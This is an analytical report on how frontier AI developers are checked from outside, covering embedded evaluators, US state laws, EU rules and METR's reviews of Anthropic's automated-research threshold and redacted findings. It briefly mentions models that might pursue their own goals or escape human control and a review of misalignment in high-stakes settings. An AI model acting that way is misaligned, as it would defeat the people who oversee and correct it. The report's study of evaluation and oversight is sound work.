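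The British institute's pre-release testing depends on developers' consent. In September Anthropic, which had worked with the institute before, declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites people who told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the institute and the wider government. A government that withdraws from the July forum does so in front of other governments, whereas the public learned of Anthropic's refusal from unnamed sources.

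### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside reviewer who has a month to review a finished report can test its reasoning but may never learn what its writers did not know. Anthropic's February Risk Report, for instance, missed the contractors' platforms where the company's biological filters were off. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's, could in principle examine such platforms without waiting to be told about them.

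Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and announced the first partnership that month. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models during training, follow decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for them.

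Accenture's independence is open to question. It and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to large firms, so Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. But it is big enough to survive without Anthropic's business, which a small testing company might not be.

METR has less of a conflict of interest. It is funded by donations, although developers give it free access to their models, and it recently secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access" and would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members have company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

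A developer's right to redact a report can limit what readers are able to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, with no close parallel in international development, where publishing how a country cut child deaths does no harm. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, without being able to check either. METR had at least secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

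OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

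That last provision discourages OpenAI from refusing without good cause. But an embedded evaluator should learn most from what employees say informally, and the rule makes that material the hardest to use. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged on 12 September. Each assessor will see what OpenAI thinks the assignment requires. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assignment resembles contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

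Between the two announcements, on 29 September, a wider group signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord says a developer should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives all their reports.

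Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps" to embedding evaluators. It does support outside checking, but a one-week audit each year could apparently satisfy its wording. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor could therefore help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then approve its own work. Desai's firm sells these assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who qualifies, but the accord does leave these points undefined. It also creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding, and in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) lists "police yourselves" among its terms.

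### What the law adds

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice turn parts of the voluntary frameworks into duties. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in late 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
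| Who receives reports | The public and the state's emergency office | The public and a new state office | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside evaluation | No duty | No duty | Before release, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

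SB 53 places its main duties on developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any significant change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part. They also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see these summaries. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

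The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic's belief that its filters covered everyone would probably qualify. A ban on lying doesn't help a company find a fault it doesn't know about, so someone has to inspect the system.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. The report argues that regulating too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave people exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. According to the report, New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and California still has to settle how detailed the safety frameworks must be,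 which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort through incident reports.

So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. Officials receive documents and the attorney general can sue, but SB 53 does not require developers to let anyone test their models. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. That will be hard, partly because few people have the skills and developers hire many of them. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, but another writer went to the California office that receives the incident reports.

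The EU goes further. Developers that follow the Code's safety chapter must use qualified independent evaluators before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and found nobody suitable. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. But the AI Act binds both companies, and it is the only arrangement described here that allows outside checks without the developer's invitation. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model and appoint experts to evaluate it.

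### What makes a check independent

Whether outsiders can rely on a check depends on who pays for it, what the checker can see, whether the checker can publish the findings, whether others use the same method, and what happens after a bad result.

| | Development goals | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Donors and UN members pay for most surveys and estimates; governments pay for their own reviews | Donors fund METR and taxpayers fund government institutes; Anthropic and Accenture fund their joint programme |
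| Access | Interviewers ask families directly, with the government's consent | The developer decides who sees internal models and records, except where EU law overrides it |
| Right to publish | UN agencies can publish over a government's objection | Evaluators can publish conclusions, but developers can remove evidence |
| Common method | Standard questionnaires and agreed indicators | A few shared tests, but different thresholds and no settled way to assess loss of control |
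| Consequence | Mostly embarrassment | Mostly embarrassment, with fines for breaking the law |

The best evidence on how auditors' funding affects their reports comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to choose and pay their own private auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues found in 2013 that these auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for particulates, when the true share was 59 per cent. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading over the limit as compliant, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

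The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Pollution auditors also have an agreed instrument and limit, which AI evaluators mostly lack. Even so, most AI evaluation today is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one, because the developer chooses the evaluators and can decide not to invite them back. METR needs developers' cooperation, though not their money, and its account of the four-company pilot shows that this affected what it published. Paying evaluators from a common fund and having someone other than the developer assign them would remove much of that pressure.

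Access matters more for checking AI than for checking development, because survey teams can ask families directly and AI evaluators have no equivalent source. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but only the company can show what it does without its filters or what an unreleased model can do. An evaluator who falls out with the company may therefore have no other way to find out.

AI also lacks a method for one evaluator to confirm another's results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science does not yet support. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could prove true or false, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The DHS questionnaires took years to develop, but they measured things that people already understood,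 such as births and deaths. Until AI evaluators have something similar, better access will make their opinions better informed, but two competent evaluators may still disagree and have no test to settle it.

Governments have rarely faced serious consequences for a bad result. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 for its inaccurate price and growth figures, but this took six years, and the Fund had never before censured a member over its data. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, SB 53's maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of that revenue, which is probably less than a day's delay to a major release would cost. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, enough to affect the developer's decisions if the Commission proved willing to impose it.

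## What happened when outsiders checked one AI threshold?

In 2026 METR twice reviewed what Anthropic had reported about its threshold for automated AI research. METR also spent eleven weeks inside the company measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic assesses AI research before other fields partly because a model that speeds up AI research could make every other danger on the company's list arrive sooner.

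### From one junior researcher to the pace of a company

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for this danger in two. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It would reach the upper one if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and how efficiently developers use it. Once a model passed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to identify the most pressing risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

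The February 2026 rewrite replaced this pair with a single threshold, which a company would cross by making two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. Some readers took crossing it to mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant twice the progress in what models can do.

Under the version in force since July, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would have without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it ever achieved without such help. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

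In Anthropic's example, a developer in an ordinary year might train with three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. If computing power still only triples that year, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which would ordinarily take three years of research.

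The April clarification mattered more than Anthropic suggested when it described the change as minor. By October, staff informally estimated their own speed-up from AI at about twelvefold, so they would probably have been well past a threshold of doubled productivity. But the February text referred to years of progress, which fits Anthropic's reading better.

The new threshold is also harder to test for. A tester can give a single model a junior researcher's tasks and see whether it can do them, but measuring a company's pace of progress requires comparing several models over many months. The July policy acknowledges that an earlier or more easily measured threshold, with milder requirements, might be sensible.

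### Sixteen colleagues and a missing answer

The lower of the two old thresholds still applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. Its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic then used the survey as the main evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

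METR examined this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR saw the survey questions, the results of some internal monitoring, and an internal review of the report, none of which Anthropic had published.

The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as sixteen who each put it at 1 per cent, but only the 1 per cent estimates would support a finding of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people write down any figure.

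Five of the 16 did not choose that option at first. Anthropic contacted these five again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody contacted the other 11, so if any of them had misread the question in the opposite direction, the mistake stayed in the results. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure and rated the problem as minor.

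Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 per cent and one missing answer. METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review but dropped the point from a second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

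Anthropic's wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. The company told staff at the start that their answers were a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and it described the key table as covering capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Even with neutral wording, staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their work. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

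METR's most important objection was that AI could make progress much faster, and bring on the same dangers, without fully automating any researcher's job. For example, AI might run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse the results while people only decide which direction to take. Even a perfect survey about replacing a junior researcher would have missed this. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for the report's assumption that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology.

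METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the Risk Report alone. The months of public use were good evidence by April, but that evidence could not have existed in February, when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

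The review took from 6 March to 27 April. Anthropic could veto its publication. METR attributed this power to the arrangement being a pilot and hoped to end it. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing. By then it also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had advised Anthropic to look for earlier signs of acceleration, such as trends in how efficiently it trains its models. The second Risk Report, published on 14 August, discussed such signs, although Anthropic may have planned this anyway. The report rated the risk from automated research as "low". A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests too.

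According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the report disclosed that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products. Anthropic acknowledged that AI had considerably sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the unpublished version as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a possibility the public wording left out.

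METR read both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In the policy's example, progress at 1.97 times the normal rate would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at twice the normal rate. No available test could reliably distinguish between those gains.

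METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the last day its report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

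The outcome depended on how the rule treated uncertainty. An estimate of 1.97 would have been enough under the "cannot rule out" rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But for automated research, the policy counts the threshold as met only "if we determine" that it is, so an uncertain result left Anthropic below it.

This review arrived sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles in about that time. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have formally requested an outside review of the August report but, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted, had not done so when METR started its review.

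Anthropic's control over such reviews was meanwhile narrowing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could still veto publication of that review or remove any passage, though it removed none. The reviewers expected different terms in future. For the November review, METR mentioned a right to remove non-public information but no veto.

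### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR also made its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked from Anthropic's records of them.

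The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so that it could include models the public never saw on the same timeline. It then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Way of estimating | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
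|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval for the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate changes much more under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The overall judgement also draws on evidence outside the table, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

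Unreleased models made a considerable difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that an earlier estimate, which Anthropic published with one of its Haiku models, was about 1.7, and that the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still have argued that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

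Any such multiple also depends on its baseline, as do estimates of the child deaths that the MDGs may have prevented. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which it warned may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained period before AI helped much. If progress in that period was 20 per cent faster than in METR's baseline, the multiple would drop from 1.9 to about 1.6.

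METR also had to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was the biggest. Another said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. METR subjectively estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase, but Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure.

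Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the study and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and saw none of the redacted material. On a strict reading, METR's central figures fall slightly short of the threshold. Suppose Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7, which is less than the required doubling. With a pace of 2.8, the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.1. The method is crude, because AI and extra staff can reinforce each other, but it shows that the case was close. Cotra's conclusion is easier to defend if it relies on the word "expect", since a company whose pace AI has multiplied by 1.7, and which is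 still speeding up, may reasonably expect to reach 2.

Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Because computing power was not growing any faster, improvements in efficiency had to come two to three times as fast. Her simple model gives equal weight to researchers' labour and to the computing power they use for experiments:

discoveries = √labour × √computing power

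With the same computing power, making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also run out faster when people find them faster, so Cotra settled on about ten times. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. However, staff gave their estimates through emoji reactions in informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate is also very uncertain, so the match does little to confirm either figure.

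Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's study, so outsiders cannot examine it. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were also redacted. Without them, nobody outside can properly assess whether Anthropic meets the automation part of the threshold.

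Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive. Readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was only commercially sensitive.

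Partway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

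Despite these limits, the published estimate was more informative than "not yet by a factor of 2", because it came with a range and a list of reasons why it might be wrong. News coverage left out some of this detail. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR had limited its claim to well-specified tasks and considered the link to broader abilities uncertain.

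### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and some of its most revealing statements about the threshold appeared in its filings for investors. Zinner compared three versions of these filings. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

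On 10 November, five days after METR's study appeared, Anthropic announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold. It reached this conclusion from its expectations about future models and its general pace of progress, not from observations of current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as past the threshold. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress.

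Test scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will add its safeguards late. A rule that counts expectations can avoid this delay, but expectations are harder to check. The filing does not name the future models or give a size or date for the expected speed-up, and Anthropic had removed its forecasts from METR's report.

METR may have influenced the decision, but the dates do not show whether it did. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet the threshold, although METR's staff had been discussing the evidence with Anthropic's researchers since August. The decision may also have reflected new models that had arrived since the summer. And companies that mislead investors in a share offering can be sued, which may have encouraged Anthropic's lawyers to disclose more than a voluntary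 safety policy required.

Crossing the threshold required little new work from Anthropic. The policy calls for security research, record-keeping, testing and Risk Reports that the company had already planned. Two security projects had been running since April, and Anthropic had declared the red-teaming goal met in October. None of this requires a pause, though the separate conditions about competitors could in principle lead to one.

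External review could have been the most significant new duty. Anthropic promises it in the policy at this threshold, but the detailed rules cover only models that the company has concluded are past the threshold. It had just declined to classify Mythos 5.2 that way. A determination about expected progress may therefore not trigger a review. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

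Anthropic's July version of the policy was still in force on 2 December. Two days earlier, the company had announced a six-week delay that addressed some of the same dangers, but it did not present the delay as a consequence of crossing the threshold.

### How a UN agency would have revised the figure

WHO and UNICEF can check a ministry's vaccination figure against a household survey, but METR had no separate source. It worked from Anthropic's own records and reached different conclusions, much as a UN statistician might after eleven weeks in the ministry with its registers. This kind of review can find a miscounted survey answer or an overly reassuring summary. But if Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models were wrong, METR's estimate would be wrong too, and METR would need to run those models itself to find out.

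The UN agencies also allow a ten-point margin for error before they overrule a ministry. Anthropic's threshold has no such margin, so the company had to treat 1.97 and 2 as different results, even though the uncertainty was many times larger than the gap between them. Anthropic could add a margin by acting whenever 2 falls within the plausible range. On METR's figures, observed progress would then also have met the threshold.

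India could not stop WHO from publishing its much higher estimate of pandemic deaths, and other researchers could examine WHO's method. METR could publish its conclusion, but not most of the evidence behind it. India had not invited WHO to check its count, whereas Anthropic gave METR access and accepted a public finding that its August report had understated the acceleration. METR would have seen very little without that cooperation.

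When a UN agency revises a country's figure, the new figure goes into the world total and the progress charts, even if the government keeps using another. METR's finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July had no official effect under the policy, because the policy gives the decision to Anthropic alone.

UN agencies normally revise their past figures as well as their current ones. FAO's new hunger figures of 2012 went back to 1990, so readers could see what the earlier reports should have shown. Anthropic has acknowledged that it recognised an earlier acceleration too late, but its November statement gives no date on which it now thinks it crossed the threshold. If it crossed in July, Anthropic spent almost four months telling the public that it had not reached its own early-warning threshold when it had.
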